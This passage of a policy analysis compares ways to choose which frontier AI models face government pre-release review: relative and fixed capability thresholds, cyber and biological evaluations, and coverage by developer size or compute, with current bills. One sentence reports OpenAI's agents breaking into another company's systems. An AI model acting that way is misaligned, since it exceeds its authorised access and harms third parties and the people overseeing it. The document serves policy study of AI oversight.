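A better reply from those who want broader coverage is that reviews of followers (companies whose best models trail the leaders') could be shorter. If testers can mostly reuse old tests on Company C's model, reviewing it might take one week instead of nine. The shortage of testers is a reason to shorten followers' reviews, but it isn't enough to justify skipping them. To justify that, a supporter of reviewing only the top models also has to show that followers' models add little danger.

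### How much danger a follower adds

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. By the time Company C releases its 82-point model, criminals have had six months to use one equally good at hacking, and Company A now sells a better one. Stopping Company C's release would therefore do little to protect anyone.

Defenders have had those six months too. Banks and software companies could have used Company A's first model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before Company C's model arrived. If they did, Company C's equally capable model is less dangerous than Company A's was. An ability is most dangerous when it first appears, because attackers might use it before defenders can respond. The June order's early access for trusted partners relies on a similar head start for defenders.

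The argument is that a model should be judged by how much its hacking help exceeds the best help an attacker can already get. A model rated at 82 points adds nothing if the best available help is rated at 95, but it adds 22 points if that help is rated at only 60.

This subtraction should use the ability that attackers can get, which may be much lower than the leader's test score. Leading companies sometimes withhold their strongest models or limit the models' hacking abilities to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with Astra. Suppose Companies A and B have good safeguards, so an attacker gets only 60 points' worth of help from their public products. Company C's safeguards are poor, so an attacker gets the full 82 points from its model. The industry-relative threshold exempts Company C because it compares that model with Company A's laboratory score, even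 though the model gives attackers 22 points more help than they could get from A or B.

The government could correct for this by setting M at the ability that the public can get. In the example, M would be 60 and the cutoff would be 55. The rule would then cover all five models in the second round, so it would no longer save any reviews. The marginal-risk argument therefore gets weaker as the leaders get better at restricting access to their abilities.

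A single score can also hide differences between models. Company A's model fails five of the 100 tasks, and Company C's model might solve some of those five. For example, Company C's model might be worse at attacking websites but better at attacking the machines that run a water plant. It can solve at most five tasks on this test that Company A's model can't, but the test doesn't include every kind of attack. A ranking of hacking ability also doesn't show which company leads in biology. To review models for both dangers, the government would need two rankings, and different companies could lead them.

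Price also matters. A criminal who wants to try thousands of targets may be able to afford Company C's model but not Company A's. Company C's release would then make attacks more common without making them more sophisticated. These points do not defeat the marginal-risk argument, but they mean that a low ranking is not enough to show that a model is harmless.

### Sparing companies that are behind

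Review can delay a release by up to 30 days even if the model passes. Company C is six months behind, and a month's wait would put it seven months behind. If its model adds little danger, the delay does little to protect the public. The public may also lose a competitor that would have kept prices down and made customers less dependent on two companies.

This is a reasonable argument about competition between American companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual argument about competition with China. Pielemeier and colleagues reported that Zuckerberg has said delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. Companies A and B hold that lead, and the relative rule delays only them. Delaying Company C would do little to weaken it. Anyone who believes Zuckerberg's warning should therefore worry more about reviewing the leaders than the followers. A supporter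 of the relative rule has to reply that the leaders' models are dangerous enough to justify the delay, which again depends on the marginal-risk argument.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that the framework, a voluntary scheme applying only to closed models, "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie. Reviewing only the best closed models would concentrate it further. But he seems to want a predictable process set out in law, since he complained that the country lacks one. If the rules stayed unclear, reviewing five companies instead of two would expose three more to the same uncertainty.

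The exemption may also help the followers less than it seems. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns after the release. An exempt company has a milder form of this problem, because it can't point to a government test that found nothing alarming if criminals misuse its model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies outside the briefings could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. If Companies C, D and E all volunteered, testers would have the same long queue that the rule was meant to prevent. The government would have to decide whether exempt companies may still ask for a review, and whether volunteers go to the back of the line.

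### A line that moves with the industry

A fixed threshold covers more models as the technology improves. In the table, a threshold of 60 covers every company after six months. The government must then hire more testers or raise the threshold. Raising it means arguing again about how much ability is dangerous, and every company near the threshold will lobby over the answer. The relative rule needs no such revision, because it covers two models in each round.

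A relative rule is also easier to keep using when the test changes. If Company A's next model solved 99 of the 100 tasks, the test would be too easy and the government would have to write a new one. With a relative rule, officials could use the new ranking immediately instead of working out which score on the new test corresponds to 60 on the old one, as a fixed line would require. They would still need to check that 5 points was a sensible margin on harder tasks.

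The steady workload in the example depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the five scores were 97, 96, 95, 94 and 93, the rule would cover all five companies, and the testers would have more than twice as much work. That is arguably the right result, since all five models would be close to the limit of what any model could do. A government that could never handle more than two reviews could instead review only the top two models, whatever their scores. But it would exempt a model one point behind, which would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

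Automatic adjustment also has a political drawback. An official raising a fixed line from 60 to 85 would have to explain why a model scoring 82 was no longer worth reviewing. Under the relative rule, that model becomes exempt because Company A improved, and no official has to decide that the public is ready for it. A government could keep the convenience of automatic adjustment and still review these exemptions by checking once a year whether the exempted models were causing harm.

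### Is the margin arbitrary?

No evidence shows that a margin of 5 points is better than 4 or 6. The choice hardly matters in the example, where any whole-number margin from 4 to 7 covers the same two companies in both rounds because of the clear gap between Company B and Company C. A margin of 8 would add Company C in the first round, and a margin of 2 would leave only Company A in both. The choice matters much more when scores are close together, and companies just inside the margin will then have a fair complaint.

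A better way to choose the margin, d, follows from the marginal-risk argument. If followers are safe because defenders have had time to prepare, d should be based on how long defenders need. Suppose banks and software companies take three months to repair most of the flaws a new model can find. At slightly more than 2 points a month, the leader gains about 6.5 points in that time, so the government should set d at 6.5 or higher. The three-month estimate might be wrong, but people could at least test it against records of how quickly organizations repair their systems.

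### Which models are state of the art?

Ramkumar's sources said that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. In the second round of the example, the term could mean only the best model, Company A's, or any model near the best, which would include Company B's.

It could also mean a model better than anything already released, in which case the order of launches would matter. If Company B launched its 91-point model first, the government would review both models, since each would beat everything released before it. If Company A launched its 95-point model first, the government would not review Company B's. Company B could therefore avoid the 30 days by waiting for Company A to launch.

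Even with a formula to fix the wording, which supporters could fairly propose, the government would still have to decide whose models count toward the best score. Suppose that in the first round someone released an open-weight model that scored 90. If that model counted, the cutoff would rise to 85 and the rule would cover none of the five companies. The open-weight model would be exempt too, so the government would review nothing, even though a very capable model had just been released.

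To prevent this, the government could count only closed American models when it calculates the cutoff. That would keep Companies A and B under review, but it conflicts with the marginal-risk argument. An attacker can use an open-weight or Chinese model as easily as a closed American one, so the government has to count every available model to measure marginal risk accurately. But counting them all would make the exemption for open-weight models much harder to defend.

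### What if a rival's model is still secret?

A company deciding when to launch a product needs to know whether it will face a review. Axios reported that companies were already asking for early clarity about models under development before the August briefing. A developer could roughly guess from its own hacking tests whether a model would cross a fixed line, but under a relative rule it would also have to guess how good its competitors' next models were.

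Suppose Company B is preparing its 91-point model, and Company A has an unreleased one that scores 97. If unreleased models count, the cutoff is 92 and Company B is exempt, but Company B can't know that. It could ask the government, as the June order allows, though the answer might reveal a trade secret. If Company B has a good estimate of its own score and officials say the model isn't covered, it can work out that a competitor has a model scoring above 96.

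The government could avoid both problems by counting only released models and fixing the cutoff for several months at a time. In the example, it would calculate a cutoff of 77 from Company A's first model and keep it for the whole six months. It would then review Company C's 82-point model as well as the two leaders, making three reviews in the second round instead of two. This would lose some of the savings, though updating the cutoff more often would reduce the loss. In return, every developer would know at the start of the period that the government wanted to review any model scoring 77 or more, and could plan its launch around the 30 days.

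## The case for one fixed capability line that applies to every developer

If officials fixed the cutoff for six months at a time, an industry-relative threshold would work like a fixed one for those six months. Supporters of a fixed capability threshold would drop the comparison between companies altogether. They would have the government name a dangerous capability, such as taking over a company's computer network without an expert's help, and review every model that has it. A developer a year behind the leaders would face the same rule as the leaders. The June order, read without the reported framework, seems to set up this kind of rule for hacking.

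The best reason to treat developers alike is that an attacker needs only one company's safeguards to fail. Suppose several companies sell models with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious safeguard failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 19 percent with two companies (1 − 0.9²) and about 47 percent with six (1 − 0.9⁶). A relative rule might exempt the four companies that add this risk. A review can't guarantee that safeguards will hold, but testers can point out the weak ones.

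### From a harm to a pass mark

Officials need a reason for where they put the line. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how to find one. It distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may become. American aviation, for example, limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to one in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must take extra safety measures.

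Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern the harm itself. But they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle whether a company should release a model. They therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

The link between the two is a risk model, which is an account of the steps that lead from an ability to a harm. Suppose a government decides that AI must not raise the yearly chance of a $100 million cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Twenty criminal groups would each attempt one attack a year with a model's help, and none could finish it without that help. Each has a 10 percent chance of getting a foothold in a suitable company's network. From there the model completes the takeover with probability c, and 2 percent of takeovers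 cause $100 million of damage. The expected number of such attacks in a year is

20 × 0.10 × c × 0.02 = 0.04c.

For numbers this small, the expected number of attacks almost equals the chance of at least one. To stay within one percentage point, 0.04c must be no more than 0.01, so c must be no more than 0.25. The line is therefore set at a model that completes a quarter of the takeovers it attempts.

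The answer depends heavily on the guesses. With 10 criminal groups the line would move to 50 percent, and with 40 it would move to 12.5 percent. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about how many malicious actors there are and what they want. That is a good reason for a government to set the line itself rather than adopt a developer's. Setting it in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after a bad result that the risk is acceptable.

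Officials next choose a test that measures c and set a pass mark for it. The pass mark should be lower than the dangerous level, because a model can improve after the test and testers may not draw out everything it can do. The right size for this buffer is hard to determine. Anthropic's first safety policy included a buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

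Progress is also too uneven for a safety margin to be reliable. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If a government had set its pass mark at tasks half as long as the dangerous ones, it would have expected eight months' warning in November and less than five in February.

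The right margin also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a harmless model crosses the line, the government wastes some testers' time and the developer may lose up to 30 days. If a dangerous model stays below it, nobody checks the model before criminals can use it. Missing a dangerous model is probably much worse, so a government can reasonably set a lower line for reviewing a model than for restricting its release.

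Koessler and colleagues would use training compute rather than capability as the first filter for choosing which models deserve scrutiny, since a developer can measure and forecast compute early. They would use capability thresholds later to decide on safety measures. Anyone who wants a capability line to determine which models are covered has to show that a short test can do the filtering cheaply enough.

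### Lines that developers already draw

OpenAI and Anthropic already apply such lines to their own models. The definitions of the cyber levels in the table come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the chemical and biological levels come from Anthropic.

| Line | What a model at this level can do | Where recent models stand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 |
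| OpenAI's Critical (cyber) | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad instruction | OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it |
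| Anthropic's CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not reached it |

OpenAI starts from the harm, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks a danger only if AI could plausibly lead to that harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, people could not already cause the harm with older tools, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. But the definitions do not include a probability. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a line stricter than necessary.

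OpenAI also has a High level for biology and chemistry, and its wording is close to Anthropic's CB-1. Both concern a person with a basic technical background and a weapon that already exists. The two competitors chose similar wording without a government telling them to, which makes a common line for every developer look more achievable.

OpenAI measures the help a model gives in biology against the tools available in 2021. A new model therefore can't fall below the line just because a competitor has released something equally dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies judge the risk their own model adds against the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed date avoids this, but over time more and more models will count as dangerous for giving help that anyone can get elsewhere.

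The companies usually treat doubtful cases as over the line. OpenAI's designation of GPT-5.3-Codex was a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, several weeks before it classified the model as Critical. A government could also review any model that might be over the line. But this gets harder as models approach the line. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgments were more subjective than it would like.

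Even a fixed line can change. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old version covered helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may be one, but based on that summary the new wording sounds harder to meet. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has made a line clearer or moved it away from its next model. A government would also have to revise its definitions sometimes, but it would have less commercial reason to relax them.

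### A simulated network attack as the test

For hacking, a government could use an existing test. AISI built "The Last Ones," a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must find out what is on it, then break into one machine after another until it controls the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

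Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The table shows which Anthropic models would meet each of three possible pass marks.

| Pass mark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, later version |
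|---|---|---|---|
| An average of at least 16 steps | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| At least 1 complete attack in 10 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| At least 5 complete attacks in 10 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The later version's six complete attacks are enough to meet the lowest pass mark, because 6 × 32 steps averaged over 10 attempts is 19.2 steps per attempt.

A pass mark of 16 steps on average would give good early warning. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the government would have started reviewing models before any could finish the attack. But it would also have reviewed models that could only get halfway, and half an attack may be of little use to a criminal without the skill to do the rest. Requiring one complete attack fits the named danger better, but a single success in 10 attempts could be luck. Requiring five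 successes would have exempted both GPT-5.5 and the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first, when they were among the most capable hacking models in the world.

With 20 criminal groups, the invented risk model put the line at 25 percent. Both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview would be over it, at 30 percent. With 10 groups, the line would be 50 percent, and only the later version of Mythos Preview would cross it. Officials who disagreed about the number of groups could therefore disagree about which models to review, even if they accepted every test result.

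The two versions of Mythos Preview also show that a developer can improve a model enough to cross the line without launching a new one. AISI noted that later iterations of the same model can change its own estimates of what leading systems can do. A fixed rule therefore has to specify when the government will test a model again. If it tested only once, a developer could submit an early version that fell just short and keep improving it.

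The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody is defending the network and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test would therefore suit a capability line that named small, weakly defended networks, but it would not be enough to show that a model meets the part of OpenAI's High level about reasonably well-defended targets.

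Failing a test can be just as hard to interpret. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower," involves industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that used Cooling Tower as its only test for attacks on factories and power plants might have found the first result reassuring.

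### When every new model crosses the line

The main objection to a fixed line is that almost every new model will soon be over it. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A line at 50 percent would have exempted GPT-5 and covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By December, OpenAI was already planning and testing as though each new model could reach its "High" level of cybersecurity capability.

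The same thing has happened with biological and chemical weapons, and it is no longer limited to the largest models. In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1. Haiku is Anthropic's small, fast model for high-volume work such as summarizing text. If CB-1 were the government's line, Anthropic alone would have needed three reviews for models it released in September and October 2026. CAISI had previously averaged about two evaluations a month for the whole industry.

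If 12 models a year crossed the line and a full review took nine weeks, the government would need 108 weeks of testing a year, more than two teams could do working year-round. If 20 models crossed it the next year, testers might rush every review, including those of the models that most needed a long one.

### Lighter reviews for familiar models

One reply is to extend the short review suggested for followers to any model that resembles one already tested. If only three of the 12 models needed nine weeks each and the other nine needed one week, the total would fall from 108 weeks to 36. OpenAI takes a similar approach to its growing number of releases. It wants quick tests it can run on every model, with occasional deeper investigations to check that the quick tests still work.

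Anthropic already does something like this. It tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, not with human experts and participants, because the model was "not at the frontier." It also assesses larger models partly by comparing them with its more capable ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 5 on automated AI research partly because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. And when Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Opus 5 (the danger that the model would act in ways the company did not intend), it relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model whose risk it had already judged very low.

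Comparing models by overall capability can miss a weaker model's particular strengths, though. Haiku 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, but it did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one task that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The result was not alarming, because Anthropic found that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Still, a weaker model might be better at something dangerous, so a light review should include a quick test of each dangerous ability instead of relying on an overall ranking.

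Comparing models from different companies is also riskier than comparing two from Anthropic. If a Meta model hacks about as well as an OpenAI model that the government has already reviewed, testers can skip much of the work on its abilities, but they learn nothing from the OpenAI review about whether Meta's filters work. A sensible light review would reuse the ability tests but examine the safeguards from scratch, so it might take longer than a week.

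Anyone who gives this reply already accepts much of the case for the relative rule, namely that testers should spend most of their time on models that can do something new. The two sides still disagree about whether a follower should get a short review or none. This matters when a follower has poor safeguards, because even a short review might reveal them. Whether a model gets a short review also depends on which models the government has already tested, not on which company is ahead. If the government had never tested a model with the ability in question, a company in fifth place would get a full review.

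### A second, higher line

The government could also keep the original line for a short check and require a full review only above a higher one. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in other industries. Regulators set two thresholds and treat risk above the upper one as unacceptable. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Below the lower one, it doesn't have to do anything more. For AI, a model at OpenAI's High level might get a week of testing and a model at its Critical level nine weeks.

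Anthropic now has, in effect, a further step between its two published levels, CB-1 and CB-2. It treats both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as above CB-1 and below CB-2, but gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also limit some biology research that could be used for good or harm. A government could add a similar step for reviews.

A higher line might not reduce the work for long. OpenAI went from its first model treated as High in cybersecurity to its first named Critical in about seven months. If other companies follow, officials will want a third line. Their reason for adding it determines whether the fixed rule has become a relative one. If they raise the line because too many models have crossed the old one, they are moving it with the industry, as they would under a relative rule, though more slowly and not automatically. But if banks and hospitals have repaired the flaws that models at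 the old level could exploit, the same ability does less harm, and officials can use the risk model to justify a higher line without considering any company's rank.

A higher line is also harder to test for. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment found that Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depended mostly on tests run by people, who looked for expert-level ideas, strategic judgment and reliable technical guidance. Those abilities are harder for a computer to score than whether a model found a secret string. If the government needs weeks of work by scarce experts to learn whether a model is above the line, it will have done much of the full review before it knows whether the model needs one.

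## The case for covering developers or training runs instead of benchmark scores

If officials need weeks of expert work to learn whether a model is above a capability line, rules that need no test become attractive, such as developer-based coverage and compute thresholds. A company knows its finances and its training compute well before anyone has agreed on what score is dangerous. Neither finances nor compute measures danger, so both rules will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Most of the laws that use these rules require reports and audits rather than a government test before release.

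### Why look at the company?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for covering developers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, co-wrote it before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They argue that AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a widely used model stays safe only while its developer keeps monitoring it and fixing new weaknesses. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe, but they supervise a whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail.

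They also argue that a rule describing models would soon be out of date because models change so quickly. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and OpenAI released o1 that same month. Much of o1's ability came from a new kind of training and from the time it spent working on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly trained with too little compute for the bill to cover it.

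Judging models one at a time also becomes harder when a product contains several. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological threats, and the other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might pass a review alone, but the two could be dangerous together. A system might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, none large enough to attract attention.

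Some dangers arise before a release or without one. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or the company could use an unreleased model in the financial markets. A year after Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. That incident involved an unreleased model, which supports their point. Proposals have since moved in this direction. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

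Their most useful argument here concerns incentives. If a rule applies only to models with dangerous abilities, a developer has a reason not to look for them. The government learns much of what it knows about these abilities from developers, so the rule would leave it with worse information. A rule based on spending removes that incentive, because a company can't escape it by testing less or scoring badly.

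Much of this supports supervising companies, which is different from testing a model before release. A 30-day test would not reveal whether a company screens its employees properly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue only about whom the law should cover. They leave open what it should require, which could range from disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants.

### The proposed trigger and its weak points

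Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. If the law didn't count planned spending, a new company might release its first powerful model before the law applied to it. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

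They also describe a hybrid, in which a single large training run would bring the whole company under the law. For example, the law could apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations, or with $100 million of compute. The duties would still extend to the company's security and internal use of AI, but the law would again depend on compute, which is difficult to measure.

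Ball and Ramakrishnan argue fairly convincingly that a company could not easily avoid the $1 billion threshold by splitting its research spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. Only a few companies could be near the threshold, so the split would be easy to notice.

A dispute about what counts as research seems more likely. The proposed definition covers work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company such as Meta would have to separate that work from the AI that selects advertisements. The distinction would matter for a company that spends $1.1 billion, but not for one that spends $20 billion.

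The second objection, which troubles them more, is that dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the leaders could help many people build biological weapons. A rule covering only the largest companies would then miss much of the danger. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and they argue that the largest developers would still need special attention because their models would be the first to show new dangers.

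Ball has also drafted a statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over 12 months and combined across companies under common control. User counts are a sensible measure of how many people a failure would affect, but they work badly as a trigger for pre-release review because a new company has no users until it has released something.

### Reviewing each large company's best model

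A rule that covers companies must also specify which of their models the government tests. Testing everything a large developer releases would be more work than the testers could handle, so the natural choice is each company's best model. In the earlier example of Companies A to E, the government would test even Company E's best model, which scores only 58 in the first round.

The main benefit is that a company can't avoid review by falling behind its competitors. Meta and SpaceX, which the reported White House framework might exempt, would almost certainly exceed a $1 billion spending threshold. The government would see each company's safeguards as well as its model's abilities, and would have a relationship with the company before its models caught up. A company would also know before it started training that it was covered, without having to guess a competitor's score.

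"Best" needs a definition, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June 2026, contains one that a government could borrow. It would require a developer to publish a report on a model if either of these is true:

- The model is materially more capable, in any of four areas of risk, than anything the developer has deployed before.
- The model has materially weaker safeguards than a model of comparable or greater ability that the developer deployed earlier. 

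The second condition would cover a less capable model that a company released with weaker filters than its more capable ones. The first condition still requires a capability test, so it would not eliminate benchmarks. But that test compares a model with the company's own earlier models, and a low score can exempt at most that one model, not the whole company.

The government's workload would be fairly predictable. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. If each submitted a new best model twice a year, the government would face 10 to 20 reviews a year. CAISI had been averaging about 24 evaluations a year, although some of those may have been much smaller than a full review. The number of reviews would rise only when another company grew large enough to be covered, whereas a fixed capability threshold covers more models as the industry improves.

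Under the rule, testers would also spend time on companies that are large but not very good at AI. Short reviews, like those suggested for followers, would reduce the waste.

### What American laws and bills require

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 has closely related definitions and duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. All three require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

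The states differ mostly in the duties they impose. New York allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, while California's deadline depends on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois adds independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as the bill's main distinguishing feature. California addresses some of the risk from companies' internal use of models by requiring developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for that use. But its legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

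The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two size categories for developers. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large developers also face an assessment by an organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

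Because those definitions use "and," a start-up that spent $4 billion over three years but earned only $40 million would not be a large developer, however capable its model. Anthropic's framework would cover the same start-up if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, because the framework's money test uses "or."

| Proposal or law | Training compute | Money | Government test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
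| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | No test | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Left open |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heaviest duties | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion on AI development, in 36 months | No; yearly private audit |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | No; independent evaluator |
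| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No test | At least $100 million a year on training compute, or at least $500 million annual AI revenue | Yes |

Americans for Responsible Innovation is the clearest example of a group that wants to combine a size rule with government review. In May 2026 it asked the administration to screen new models from larger developers for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, CNA reported. A company whose model failed would no longer be eligible for government contracts. CAISI would lead the writing of mandatory requirements, and Congress would create an office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. The group's $100 million threshold counts only compute, but even allowing for that, it is much lower than Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. It could therefore cover several mid-sized companies and give CAISI more work.

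A compute threshold can also trigger government testing. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a high compute threshold to take part in a federal testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy their models, even as open-weight releases, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

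OpenAI has proposed a milder rule, a mandatory CAISI evaluation that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that a developer could also release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on CAISI's capacity to test models in time. Limited testing capacity would affect any broad rule for review. Requiring 20 companies to publish a safety framework costs the government little, but testing a model from each of them might take years of testers' time. A size threshold that works well in a reporting law might therefore be much too low for pre-release review.

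### Anthropic's draft and its private evaluators

Anthropic has tried to avoid the shortage of government testers by relying on private ones. In autumn 2026 it showed some members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. If the bill keeps the framework's definition, it covers a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and meets one of the two money tests in the table. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) uses the framework's criteria to describe who would have to comply, but the draft can still change.

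Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly examine the company and its frontier models. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend it.

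Under the June framework, evaluators would see the company's full risk report, including the parts removed from the public version, and get access to its most capable models. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company about the level of risk. This is closer to auditing a company's reasoning than to the independent hacking and weapons tests that CAISI runs, although the evaluators could also examine models themselves.

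The obvious weakness is that a company would choose and pay its own evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall but objected that evaluators would not need a government license. He expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Ramakrishnan, who favors covering large developers, still called the bill "astonishingly bad." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected both reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

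Anthropic's federal affairs chief, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping." He also said the draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz's second post on the subject. That would go further than most rules triggered by a model's release. But the government would rely heavily on an evaluator to report problems, and it might not see a model before the public did.

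The draft would also replace parts of the state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it, the federal definition of a covered developer would matter much more than the states' definitions.

### The European Union's mixed rule

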